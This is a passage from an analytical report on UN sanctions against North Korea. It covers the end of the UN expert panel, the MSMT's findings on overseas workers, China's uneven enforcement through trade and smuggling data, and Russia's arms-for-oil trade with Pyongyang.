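On 28 March thirteen members voted for the extension, Russia voted against and China abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the panel had been reduced to "playing into the hands of Western approaches" and to analysing newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement that Russia wanted to hide its own violations.

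According to NK News' *Russia calls sanctions panel an ‘obedient tool’ of North Korea’s foes*, Russia's foreign ministry later blamed the panel's end on the West's refusal to accept the sunset clause. Russia had a genuine grievance about sanctions it could not get lifted, but ending the panel did nothing to lift them. Until the last days, other members hoped for a "technical rollover", a plain extension that would have left Russia free to keep arguing for a sunset clause. Many diplomats concluded that Moscow had intended to use its veto all along. By then Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles and the panel was investigating the trade, which explains the timing better than the grievance does. In April Russia said it would propose its own resolution on the panel, but it found little support and dropped the idea.

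China had backed the sunset clause, but it did not vote against the panel. After the veto it sent a senior official to Pyongyang, which some observers took as a sign that Beijing was uneasy about how close Russia and North Korea had become. But China did not try to get the decision reversed, and it opposed any monitoring of the sanctions outside the Security Council.

The 1718 Committee still reports to the Council, but it has lost the staff who gathered and checked its evidence. Its chair may in principle collect information from governments, UN agencies and private researchers, though Green and colleagues point out that Russia or China can use the consensus rule to stop the chair from inviting a speaker or asking a state for information. Any member can still raise a violation in the Council itself, where the consensus rule does not apply, but Russia and China can then dismiss the evidence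 as one government's claim.

### A monitor outside the UN

Diplomats considered several replacements for the panel. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could have created an investigative body like the one it set up for Syria in 2016. Japan and South Korea doubted that enough members would vote for it, since many governments think North Korea does not concern them and did not want to quarrel with China and Russia. Others proposed a monitoring group outside the UN. Lopez noted that many states found this too hostile because it resembled a new alliance against North Korea, and he feared that the will to replace the panel would fade over the summer.

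Monitoring continued after the UN panel ended. In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Green and colleagues had suggested an office in a neutral country with staff from states that are not American allies, but the MSMT consists of the United States and its close partners. It includes three of the Security Council's five permanent members, but not China and Russia, which it most often accuses of violations.

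The MSMT has no UN mandate. No government is obliged to answer its questions, and it has no sanctions committee to act on its findings. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second that October, on cyber theft and computer workers with false identities. Its information comes from member governments and open sources such as news reports, and the cyber report also includes information from private companies.

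The MSMT tells governments what it is about to publish. Before releasing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* on 16 September 2026, it notified 35 countries, nearly all of those the report identifies. It printed the replies that contained new and substantive information or described action against the workers, and it offered to publicize later investigations and repatriations. This gives accused governments a chance to correct mistakes, although the MSMT decides which replies are substantive.

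### Counting workers without access

The 2026 report finds North Koreans still working in at least 17 countries, years after the December 2019 deadline for sending them home. The table gives the MSMT's main estimates. The row for other countries is the total minus the figures for China and Russia.

| Place | North Korean workers | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20,000 to 70,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 went home between 2023 and 2025; about 10,000 arrived from January 2025 to January 2026 |
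| Russia | 15,000 to 30,000 at the end of 2025 | Growing |
| Other countries | 600 to 1,280 | Not given |
| Total | 35,600 to 101,280 | |

The MSMT estimates that the workers earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages, and sometimes takes more than they earn, which leaves some workers in debt to it. North Korean officials also control whom the workers may meet.

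The team expects the number of North Korean workers in China to grow, and a separate account from the border city of Dandong also suggests an increase. In spring 2026 an unnamed source told Daily NK, a Seoul news site, that most factories there needing cheap labour wanted North Koreans, and that arrivals through the city could reach around 10,000 within two or three months.

The findings on Russia implicate the state more directly. The MSMT says the Russian government created a student visa scheme to disguise the workers, some of whom build military drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Monthly wages in Russia may be up to five times those in China, which helps explain why North Korea sends workers there. The report also has sections on a Russian arts college, a labour contract with a named Russian company, and Russia Post, the national postal service, which the MSMT accuses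 of working with a North Korean intelligence agency to bring in workers.

The size of the drone workforce is less certain. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones*, a news article on the report, gives the MSMT's estimate as up to 25,000. That is more than the team's lower estimate for all North Korean workers in Russia, so it can be right only if the true total is near the top of the team's range.

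The total for all countries is just as imprecise, with an upper end nearly three times its lower end. The two ends are roughly the sums of the highest and lowest figures for each country. In December 2019 RFA (Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster) cited a South Korean foreign ministry estimate of 70,000 to 100,000 workers abroad at the end of 2017, when the Council ordered them home. Compared with that estimate, the 2026 range could mean anything from a fall of almost two thirds to a rise of more than 40 percent. Although the MSMT can show that many workers stayed or returned, its count is too imprecise to establish whether the ban reduced their number.

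The headcount and income estimates are also hard to reconcile. The team puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year. At that wage, it would take 60,000 workers to earn $450 million, and most of the workers are in China, where pay is lower. Either the true headcount is well above the low end of its range, or a small number of highly paid workers earn much of the money. North Korean computer specialists in China and Russia, for example, may earn up to $10,000 a month.

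The MSMT expresses "high confidence" in its report. That is reasonable for the claim that the workers are there, but less so for their number, which outsiders have to infer from border traffic, visas, leaked documents and the accounts of people who have seen a factory. Chinese and Russian immigration officials hold entry and exit records that could narrow the range considerably, but their governments have no reason to share them. The old UN panel could not demand those records either, although its UN mandate made its questions harder to dismiss.

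### The response in October 2026

Governments in the MSMT followed the report with sanctions. On 12 October the European Union listed three people and four organizations. One was Samolet Group, a Russian property developer that had employed North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*. On 23 October Australia listed two North Koreans and two companies over the placement of computer workers in remote jobs, citing the MSMT's findings. The United States had already sanctioned all four, according to iTnews' *Australia sanctions North Korean IT worker bosses and financiers*.

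The United States sanctioned ten people and one organization on 28 October. The organization is a North Korean-controlled centre in Russia, and six of its computer workers had together earned it more than $750,000 since 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). The same day, the eleven MSMT states and the European Union urged all UN members, "especially permanent members of the Security Council", to carry out the resolutions, according to Anews' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026).

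None of the three rounds listed a Chinese company, although China hosts most of the workers. The targets were North Korean or Russian, and the American and Australian lists dealt with computer workers, who are probably a small part of the workforce. The three rounds therefore posed little threat to Chinese factory owners who employ North Korean seamstresses in Dandong.

North Korea had already condemned the report in September. Its foreign ministry called the team's work illegal and said that no third party could investigate relations based on treaties between sovereign states (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*). It also dismissed the MSMT as an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). After the October listings, it told the United States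 and its partners to admit their "strategic failure". As reported in the press, North Korea didn't deny in either reply that it sends workers abroad.

### Whether the reports can be trusted

Russia and China argued against a body like the MSMT before it existed. Russia called even the UN panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's enemies, and Chinese diplomats said that monitoring outside the Council would undermine the Council's authority. Green and colleagues predicted in May 2024 that both countries would reject any outside monitor as untrustworthy, however well its founders protected its independence.

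The objection has some merit. All eleven MSMT members oppose North Korea's weapons program, and most of them arm Ukraine against Russia. The members choose what the team reports on, and outsiders cannot examine the intelligence they contribute. The UN panel also reported on the humanitarian harm that sanctions cause and sometimes recommended easing them, whereas the MSMT describes its task as reporting violations and evasion. The MSMT has no Chinese or Russian experts to challenge weak claims or suppress strong ones.

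The MSMT is partisan but may still be right, and others can test many of its claims because it names colleges, companies and factories. In October 2026 the rights group GRC published its own investigation of North Korean labour in Russia. The Straits Times' *Moscow, Pyongyang back network sending workers to Russian factories, report says* (2026) summarizes GRC's findings that a broker network backed by Pyongyang brings in workers on student visas and places them at sites that include a military rations factory. Similar methods were already in use in 2019, when workers in Russia told RFA that they were using training programs and tourist visas to get around the coming deadline.

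Some governments outside the group have acted on its findings too. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering computer workers' earnings and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger, and Vietnam and Laos also took steps (Greig, 2026, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*). The MSMT wrote the report that the headline attributes to the UN.

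These checks support particular findings but do little to support the totals, which depend on information the member governments have not published. A UN panel would have the same difficulty, but Russia and China would have helped to appoint it. The eleven governments evidently see value in that. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*, released by the British foreign ministry in September 2026, they asked the Security Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure, a decision Russia could veto again.

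## How far China enforced the sanctions on North Korea

In 2000 China, South Korea and Japan each accounted for about a fifth of North Korea's trade. South Korea and Japan later cut almost all of theirs, and by 2022 China's share was above 95 percent (Haggard and Zhang 2024, *China-DPRK Trade*). *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* describes how, under the early, narrower sanctions, trade with China offset the trade other countries had cut off. When the Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports in 2016 and 2017, the effect of the bans therefore depended mainly on Chinese customs officers, coastguards and banks.

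From early 2018, Chinese customs recorded almost no trade with North Korea in banned goods. China enforced the same bans loosely at sea, where cargo did not have to go through customs, and by 2019 North Korea was earning substantial sums from smuggling.

### Measuring enforcement with China's own figures

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so researchers use "mirror statistics", which are its trading partners' records of the trade. The Chinese figures come from the customs service, which also enforces the bans, so an official who lets a banned shipment through has no reason to record it.

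China's trade figures are still useful, because China seems to leave trade out more than it falsifies what it reports. 38 North's *China-North Korea Trade* (2020) assumed that customs officers apply the sanctions at official crossings while the authorities mostly ignore smuggling elsewhere. The known gaps in the figures are omissions. China has not reported its crude oil exports to North Korea since 2013, although it apparently sends about 525,000 tons a year. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, China moved four months of trade with the country into the category "other Asia, not elsewhere specified".

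KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, combines the records of many countries and adds its own estimate of the crude oil they omit, according to the data website North Korea in the World. Its figures can therefore differ widely from China's. For 2020, Chinese customs recorded $491 million in exports to North Korea, while KOTRA's figure, given in Asia Economy's *North Korea's Foreign Trade Fell 73.4% Year-on-Year Last Year Due to Sanctions* (2021), was $712.8 million. Crude probably accounts for most of the difference. Some countries also confuse North Korea with South Korea in their trade records.

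None of these records includes smuggling, so researchers also track ships. Large vessels broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but a crew can switch the transmitter off. The Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights and the British research group Data Desk compared AIS records with satellite photographs of five North Korean ports. Only 14 to 33 percent of the ships in the photographs also appeared in the AIS records, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's port activity jumps fivefold since 2019, suggesting illicit coal trade* (2026).

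Photographs seldom show what a ship is carrying, and satellites can miss an oil transfer between two tankers at sea if it happens between passes. At a land crossing, an analyst can count the trucks in a photograph but cannot tell whether they are carrying flour or machine parts.

Prices inside North Korea offer a way to check enforcement without relying on Chinese records. If an import ban works, the banned goods should become scarcer and more expensive. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses price data from 2013 to 2019 for more than 70 products in six North Korean cities, bought from a company whose contacts visit the markets every week. Products under import sanctions rose in price by about 38 percent, which is hard to explain unless fewer of them were getting in. But there was no such increase in Pyongyang, and the researchers suggest that the ruling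 elite diverted supplies to the capital.

The exchange rate is harder to interpret. The North Korean won kept roughly the same black-market value for years after 2013, although a country that loses its export income but keeps importing should run short of foreign currency and see its own currency fall. 38 North called the long-predicted currency crunch a "mirage" in 2020. North Korea must have been earning money that the trade figures missed, receiving aid or spending its reserves. The won has since weakened sharply, but that does not necessarily mean sanctions tightened. South Korea's central bank thinks a key cause was the recovery of imports from China after 2022, which raised demand for foreign currency.

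### Trade since 2017

The table uses the Chinese customs series. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the figures for the first nine months of 2017 and 2026, and Rappler (2021) gives those for 2020. *North Korea Records Largest Ever Trade Deficit with China Last Year* (Hwang, 2020) summarizes a South Korean trade association's report, which provides the 2019 figures and the growth rates used to calculate those for 2018. The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) gives the 2025 total and the latest figures. *Trucks line up as long-delayed China-North Korea bridge officially opens* (2026) gives Chinese exports for 2025, and the last column for that year is the total minus those exports.

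| Period | Total trade | China's exports to North Korea | China's imports from North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Sept 2017 | $4 billion | Not given | Not given |
| 2018 | about $2.41 billion | about $2.22 billion | about $195 million |
| 2019 | $2.81 billion | $2.59 billion | $216 million |
| 2020 | $539 million | $491 million | $48 million |
| 2025 | $2.74 billion | $2.3 billion | about $440 million |
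| Jan–Sept 2026 | $2.27 billion | $1.79 billion | $484 million |
| Jan–Oct 2026 | $2.53 billion | nearly $2 billion | over $500 million |

The Straits Times puts the 2019 total slightly lower, at $2.79 billion. AsiaNews' *For Pyongyang, pandemic more harmful to trade with China than international sanctions* (2020) reports that trade fell 57.4 percent in 2018, which fits the table if trade for all of 2017 was somewhat more than $5 billion.

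The first nine months of 2017 make a reasonable baseline because they are the last long stretch before the widest bans took effect. Some sanctions already applied, since the Council had restricted coal in 2016 and banned it in August 2017. North Korea's reported trade with the world had also been falling since 2014, partly because commodity prices dropped.

Trade in the first nine months of 2026 was only 57 percent of its level in the same months of 2017, before adjusting for inflation. It was on course to pass the 2019 total, which press reports call the pre-pandemic high, and in April it reached its highest monthly level since December 2017. But full sanctions were already in place in 2019, so passing that year's total would not show that sanctions had ended.

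### Lawful and banned goods

The totals include both trade the Council allows and trade it bans. In the next table, the official records column relies mainly on 38 North's study of 2017 to 2019. The 2025 estimates for coal and refined oil come from South Korea's intelligence service, as relayed by an opposition lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026).

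| Goods | UN rule | Chinese records | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigs, eyelashes, watches and tungsten from North Korea | Lawful | Growing since 2017 | |
| Coal from North Korea | Banned | Almost none | About 1.5 million tons exported in 2025 |
| Garments from North Korea | Banned | None | Chinese cloth still goes to North Korea |
| Machinery, vehicles and electrical goods from China | Banned | Almost none, apart from exempted aid | Chinese cars and phones common in Pyongyang |
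| Crude oil from China | Capped at 4 million barrels a year | No reports since 2013 | About 525,000 tons a year |
| Refined oil from all suppliers | Capped at 500,000 barrels a year | Small amounts | Over seven times the cap in 2025 |

China's lawful exports to North Korea held steady after the sanctions and grew by more than 10 percent in 2019. North Korea's lawful exports grew from almost nothing. In April 2026, tungsten, wigs, false eyelashes and similar goods made up around 60 percent of what China bought from North Korea, according to *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji, 2026). North Korean workers make the wigs from hair that China sends them. Lawful trade gives both sides a reason to obey the sanctions when they can, since neither has to pay a smuggler.

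North Korea's exports to all countries fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $469 million in 2025, according to KOTRA figures reported by The Korea Times (2026), while imports recovered to $2.66 billion. Total trade can therefore rebound while the export bans still hurt, because the sanctions ban most of North Korea's former exports but have never covered most of its imports. The low export figure shows that official trade in coal, garments and seafood has not returned to near its old scale, and that wig exports have not replaced the lost income.

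Chinese customs records do not show that the banned exports stopped. Garments are the best example. Customs has recorded no clothes coming from North Korea since 2017, but Chinese firms still send cloth there for sewing. If the sewing had ended, the cloth shipments should have collapsed too, but they fell by nearly a third in 2018 and rose again in 2019. 38 North also noticed that North Korea had not switched to making shoes and hats, which the textile ban arguably does not cover, and inferred that it was still secretly exporting large quantities of clothes. Clothing earns thin profits and Chinese buyers could easily turn to Vietnam, so this trade could only survive if smuggling was cheap and carried little risk, which suggests lax policing more directly than any count of ships does.

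Customs categories can also make lawful trade look like a breach. The iron and steel category includes ferrosilicon, an alloy that 38 North lists among North Korea's lawful exports. Haggard and Zhang saw traces of evasion in China's recorded purchases of North Korean iron and steel, which made up 46 percent of its very small imports from the country in 2021, but some of those purchases may have been ferrosilicon.

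The Chinese cars and smartphones in Pyongyang are stronger evidence of a breach. Recent visitors told Reuters that both are everywhere in the capital. Some may be old or may have come through other countries, but someone has been bringing in goods that barely appear in customs records.

The trade deficit, $2.19 billion in 2025, does not measure Chinese leniency either. North Korea may pay for its extra imports with money from arms sales to Russia, stolen cryptocurrency or the wages of its workers in China, as well as from smuggled coal.

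### Separating the sanctions from the border closure

In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out the coronavirus. It did not restart rail freight until January 2022, and then only with interruptions. Trade figures from these years are poor evidence of Chinese enforcement, because North Korea itself was blocking the goods.

In 2018 the sanctions reduced North Korea's exports far more than its imports. China's purchases dropped to almost nothing, while its sales fell by about 30 percent, including estimated crude oil. The border closure reduced both almost equally, cutting China's purchases by 78 percent in 2020 and its sales by 81 percent. Trade in food and plastics, which the sanctions allowed, also stopped.

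Traffic at the main crossing fell just as abruptly. Satellite pictures show about 88 percent fewer vehicles in April 2020 than in September 2019, according to *Imagery Analysis of Rail and Road Traffic Between Dandong and Sinuiju*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trade recovered slowly. It reached a six-month high in March 2021 with Chinese exports of $12.98 million, according to Zhou, in *China-North Korea trade jumps after pandemic slump but sanctions curb business*. The monthly average in 2019 had been over $200 million.

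Smuggling collapsed too. South Korean researchers cited by Haggard and Zhang estimated that North Korea's illegal coal sales fell from $116 million in 2019 to $77 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2021. China deserves little credit for that fall, because North Korea had told its guards to shoot anyone crossing the border illegally.

North Korea's trade with China probably fell more in dollars in 2018, under sanctions, than in 2020, when the border closed during the pandemic. It fell by more than $2.6 billion in 2018 and about $2.3 billion in 2020. The South Korean trade association whose figures AsiaNews reported concluded that the pandemic had harmed this trade more than the sanctions had. That is true in percentage terms, but sanctions had already halved the trade before the border closed.

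The years 2018 and 2019 therefore give the clearest view of what the sanctions did, so it helps that the price study ends there. The years since 2023 are also informative, because the border closure no longer explains much of the gap with 2017. By 2025, China's exports to North Korea were close to their 2019 level, and its imports from North Korea were about double their 2019 level.

### Coal and oil at sea

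The evidence against China is strongest in its own coastal waters. Haggard and Zhang summarize what the UN Panel of Experts reported for 2020:

- American ships saw fuel-smuggling vessels in Chinese coastal waters on 32 occasions.
- Ships carried banned goods, mostly coal, from North Korea to China 555 times.
- Chinese-flagged barges sailed to North Korea and returned to Chinese ports with illegal cargo 155 times.

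China could not blame another flag state for the barges, and it could have inspected any of these ships on arrival.

The trade in refined oil was just as visible. China told the 1718 Committee that it had delivered a little over 5,000 tons in 2020, and Russia reported 12,800 tons, which together were well within the annual cap. But a UN member, probably the United States, counted 121 further deliveries in the first nine months of the year that no supplier had reported. By a very rough estimate, these came to about 1.7 million barrels if the tankers were a third full and about 4.6 million if they were 90 percent full. Even the lower figure is over three times the annual cap.

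Some of these deliveries came from Russia or changed hands far from China, so the excess does not reflect Chinese conduct alone. Most of the sellers were probably private traders, and China may have failed to catch them without approving of the smuggling. But China had tools that it did not use, and it was slow to answer the UN panel's questions. *Russia and China Obstruct UN Reporting on North Korea* (2020), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours tougher sanctions, quotes an official as saying that both governments ignored or dismissed the panel's inquiries, particularly those with clear evidence of banned oil sales.

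North Korea earned more from fishing rights than from coal. Resolution 2397 forbids it to sell these rights, yet the same South Korean researchers estimated that it earned $246 million from them in 2019, mainly from Chinese boats. Smuggled coal brought the total to about $362 million, well above the $216 million in goods that China officially bought from North Korea that year, so judging enforcement by customs figures alone would miss more than half of the income.

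Recent evidence suggests that enforcement has loosened further. The port study by the Citizens' Alliance and Data Desk counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. More than 3,000 of the 2025 sightings were at Nampo, the main coal port. *North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring* (Sokolin 2026) reports that Chinese-flagged ships have largely replaced ships flying other flags.

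The fivefold rise in sightings does not mean coal exports rose fivefold. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) points out that the count covers every cargo ship of sufficient size, whatever it carried. A ship waiting in port might also appear in several photographs. The 1.5 million tons in South Korea's estimate would fill fewer than 40 large bulk carriers, or about 300 ships of 5,000 tons each. Either most of the sightings had nothing to do with coal or the estimate is much too low. The Citizens' Alliance takes the second view, calling the estimate a "bare minimum".

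Resolution 2321 capped annual coal exports at 7.5 million tons, worth about $400 million, or $53 a ton. At that price, 1.5 million tons would bring in around $80 million. Adding this to the reported exports for 2025 would still give a total below a third of the 2017 value. If the South Korean figure is roughly right, the coal ban is being widely violated but still limits exports.

The exemption for Russian coal shipped through Rajin, in the Rason area, makes it hard to tell whether some of the trade was legal. The Citizens' Alliance traced seven voyages in which the bulk carrier Jianxin Phoenix delivered about 273,000 tons of coal from Rason to Chinese ports. Satellite images suggest that this ship or similar ones loaded coal there at least 20 times between May 2024 and June 2026. The trade was legal if the coal was Russian, but the ship repeatedly switched off its AIS transmitter before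 reaching Rason and switched it back on afterwards, which a lawful trader would have little reason to do. The Citizens' Alliance suspects that North Korea mixes its own coal into the Russian stockpile.

Ham (2026), a reporter for Voice of America's Korean service, noted that China is the only country still sending the Council figures on refined oil. Its reports include products that are not really fuel, such as petroleum jelly and lubricants. In the same interview, Neil Watts, a former member of the UN panel, said North Korea was building larger oil tanks at Nampo. He argued that other governments struggle to catch North Korea's ships because the ships rarely need to visit any country but China. South Korea has detained one sanctioned ship, and Watts thinks such seizures deter other owners, but few states make them.

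Listing more ships would help only if the 1718 Committee agreed to it. In May 2026, ten governments and the EU's diplomatic service accused five named vessels of breaking the coal and iron ore bans, in a joint statement carried in Arabic by the news site Sada El-Balad. They also complained that the Committee had still not acted on seven ships proposed for listing in December 2025.

### The Bank of Dandong

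The United States tried to change Chinese conduct by penalizing a small Chinese bank. In June 2017 the US Treasury declared the Bank of Dandong a "primary money laundering concern", saying it had given companies tied to North Korea's weapons programs access to the international financial system. In November the Treasury barred American banks from keeping accounts for the bank, which cut it off from most dollar payments.

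China voted for three more rounds of sanctions between August and December 2017, and by early 2018 banned goods had almost disappeared from its customs records. Supporters of secondary sanctions can reasonably cite this sequence as evidence that such sanctions changed China's conduct.

But it is unclear from this case whether the action against the bank caused the change. In the same period, North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and its most powerful nuclear device, and China also faced the threat of much wider American sanctions on its firms. Beijing might have acted for any of these reasons.

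Later events suggest that the American rule had little effect on smuggling, if any. It stayed in force in 2019, yet North Korea's estimated coal smuggling rose from nothing to $116 million, and its smuggled fuel imports rose from $152 million to $226 million. North Korean money also kept moving through other Chinese banks. According to the UN panel, a company in Shenyang used Chinese accounts to launder more than $28 million for North Korean computer workers between 2020 and 2022.

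The action was also a weak test of what pressure could achieve. Losing dollar access threatens a bank's survival but hardly affects a barge owner who takes payment in cash or yuan. The United States never took the same step against any of China's largest banks, which would have been a far greater threat but would also have done far more damage to American and world finance.

### The New Yalu bridge

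On 15 October 2026 China and North Korea opened a four-lane road bridge across the Yalu River, between Dandong and the North Korean city of Sinuiju. The bridge had been finished but unused since 2014. China paid the whole cost, about 2.2 billion yuan (nearly $300 million), according to RMF24's *Czekali na to 12 lat* (2026), a Polish news report.

The New Yalu River Bridge opened 12 years late because North Korea had failed to build the connecting roads and customs buildings on its side, not because China was enforcing sanctions. ETV Bharat's *New China-North Korea Bridge Opens After More Than A Decade Of Delay* (2026) mentions speculation that Pyongyang feared depending more on China or resented China's votes for sanctions. A South Korean researcher quoted in The Business Times' *China, North Korea open New Yalu River Bridge* (2026) thinks North Korea may have treated the bridge as a bargaining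 chip.

The old bridge nearby, which opened in 1943, was a bottleneck. It carries both trains and road traffic, lets trucks cross in only one direction at a time and cannot take any over 20 tonnes, according to Global Times' *New China-DPRK border bridge over Yalu River opens to traffic* (2026). More than 70 percent of official trade between the two countries passes along this route.

Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean specialist quoted in Africanews' *China and North Korea open New Yalu River Bridge after 12-year delay* (2026), estimates that the new bridge could triple or quadruple cargo traffic, particularly in heavy machinery and construction materials. UN sanctions ban industrial machinery, so part of that growth would need UN exemptions or Chinese customs officers willing to ignore the ban. Lim does not expect the bridge to fully restore pre-sanctions trade right away.

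Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul, told ETV Bharat that the bridge could carry goods that break the sanctions, but that its traffic might be easier to see and inspect than smuggling. That helps only if Chinese customs officers inspect it. Foreign analysts have to rely on satellite images, which in late November showed dozens of heavy trucks near the Chinese entrance and lines of vehicles waiting at customs. Some were probably carrying food, since China's shipments of wheat flour to North Korea rose 40 percent in the first ten months of the year. If the trucks start carrying machinery, it should appear in Chinese customs figures, unless the officers who let it through don't record it.

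## Russia's arms trade with North Korea and Iran

Until 2023 Russia treated the North Korea sanctions much as China did. North Korean workers stayed on, tankers delivered unreported fuel, and officials could blame private firms for much of it. In September 2023 the Russian state itself began importing North Korean ammunition, although Russia had voted in 2009 to ban all countries from buying it. Russian-flagged ships and military aircraft carried the cargo, so the government could not easily blame smugglers or lax customs checks.

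Most of the public detail comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report by the eleven governments that took over the UN panel's work. Many of its claims rest on one unnamed member government's word, and the report doesn't describe that government's methods. Others rest on missile debris, ship tracking or satellite images. The table lists the main transfers, the best public evidence for them, and the paragraphs they breach, which come from four resolutions that Russia voted for.

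| Transfer | Paragraphs breached | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea to Russia** | | |
| Shells, rockets and guns | 1718, para. 8(b); 1874, para. 9 | Ship tracking, port images, weapons found in Ukraine |
| Ballistic missiles | 1718, para. 8(b); 1874, para. 9 | Debris examined by UN experts and private investigators |
| Troops, trained by Russia | 1718, para. 8(c); 1874, paras. 9 and 10; 2270, paras. 6 and 9 | Admissions by both governments |
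| **Russia to North Korea** | | |
| Refined oil above the cap | 2397, para. 5 | Satellite images of tankers |
| Air defense and jamming equipment | 1718, para. 8(a); 1874, para. 10; 2270, para. 6 | Government statements only |
| Missile data and advice | 1718, para. 8(c); 1874, para. 10 | Government statements, reports of better accuracy |
| Banking in rubles | 2270, para. 33 | Government statements only |

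### Shells and missiles

The ammunition first travelled by rail. As Russia's demand for shells grew, the two countries moved most of the trade to ships. Four Russian vessels, the Angara, Maria, Lady R and Maia-1, collected containers at Rajin, and images show all four at the port. Russia had won a coal exemption for Rajin in 2016. Trains then took the munitions from ports in the Russian Far East to depots in the southwest, nearer to Ukraine. Missiles and their launchers went mainly by rail or military cargo plane, and the MSMT lists six aircraft by registration number.

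Estimates of the number of shells differ widely. One MSMT government says ships delivered up to 9 million rounds in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. Reuters, which mapped the group's findings, counted 64 shipments and nearly 16,000 containers.

The gap is much smaller for containers. The MSMT government counts just over 20,000. Analysts can count voyages and estimate a ship's load from images, but they have to guess what a closed container holds. The government's total may also include more kinds of ammunition. Even the lowest estimate is about 210,000 rounds a month.

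The physical evidence is strongest for the missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of a missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. It identified the missile as North Korean from the bolt pattern around the igniter, the actuators that steer the exhaust and Korean characters on some parts. Three members of the UN panel visited Ukraine that April and reached the same conclusion, according to press accounts of their confidential report. Ukraine stood to benefit from this finding, but faking all of these features well enough to fool both teams would have been hard.

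Investigators documented four more missiles that August. One had a part stamped "113", possibly the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar, which counts from the birth of the country's founder in 1912. If so, the missile went from factory to battlefield within about eight months, which means Russia was buying newly made weapons rather than using up ones it had acquired before the embargo.

The number of missiles North Korea has sent Russia is less certain than their origin. One MSMT government estimates that at least 100 were sent in 2024. Hwang Se-woong (2026) of the Korean site iNews24 reports that Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told CNN that North Korea had supplied at least 150 before August 2025 and agreed to send 120 more.

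### Troops

North Korea sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Russia in late 2024, and they fought Ukrainian forces in the Kursk region. The resolutions do not mention sending troops to fight for another country, but they ban military training or assistance to or from North Korea, so the MSMT bases its case on training. Russian instructors taught the North Koreans to use artillery and drones and to clear trenches, which the ban clearly covers.

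Satellite images from October 2024 showed several hundred suspected North Korean soldiers at two bases in the Russian Far East. Such images became less important after Russia and North Korea acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. In November 2026, President Vladimir Putin told a visiting North Korean official that Russia would never forget the soldiers' heroism and that it planned a monument in Kursk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Putin hails North Korean troops' role in Kursk at Kremlin talks*.

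By August 2026, South Korean military intelligence estimated that North Korea had sent a total of more than 16,000 troops, according to The Korea Times' *No signs of additional deployment of NK troops to Russia detected* (2026). Ukraine puts the total at 25,000, counting soldiers sent as replacements. Skibitskyi said about 8,500 were still in Russia, including about 1,000 engineers and mine clearers and 400 drone operators. *All the Way With Moscow* (Lim and Lee, 2026) says an estimated 16,000 remained in the Kursk region, but this is hard to reconcile with the South Korean total unless almost nobody had died or gone home.

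South Korea estimates that about 2,000 North Korean soldiers have been killed, according to Kurdistan24's *Russia, North Korea Agree to ‘Long-Term’ Military Cooperation*. Ukrainian intelligence counts 7,058 casualties, including 2,251 it calls "irrecoverable".

### What Russia gave in return

Neither government has published prices, so outsiders cannot match particular shipments of shells to particular payments. Britain's deputy UN ambassador nevertheless spoke of "arms-for-oil exchanges" in an April 2026 statement, which the British foreign ministry released as *Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*.

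The oil is the best documented part of the payment. The deliveries that two governments reported to the 1718 Committee for 2024 came to about 60 percent of the 500,000-barrel cap on refined products. The Open Source Centre and the BBC found that more than a dozen North Korean tankers made 43 visits to one terminal in the Russian Far East between March and October of that year, and estimated that they took on over a million barrels. Satellite images can't show exactly how much a tanker loaded, but these visits alone would have exceeded the cap unless the tankers took less than half the estimated amount. Oil supplied in payment for shells would also be hard to reconcile with the livelihood condition.

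The evidence for air defense transfers is much weaker. An MSMT government says Russia delivered at least one Pantsir, a vehicle with two 30 mm cannons and anti-aircraft missiles, but the report says only that Russia "is believed to have" supplied other short-range systems and jamming equipment. It includes no photographs of any of this equipment in North Korea. Skibitskyi also says Pyongyang has the Pantsir and has asked for the S-400, a long-range system. Even a few modern vehicles would matter because, according to the defence publisher Janes, North Korea relies mainly on anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles, some of them designs from the 1960s.

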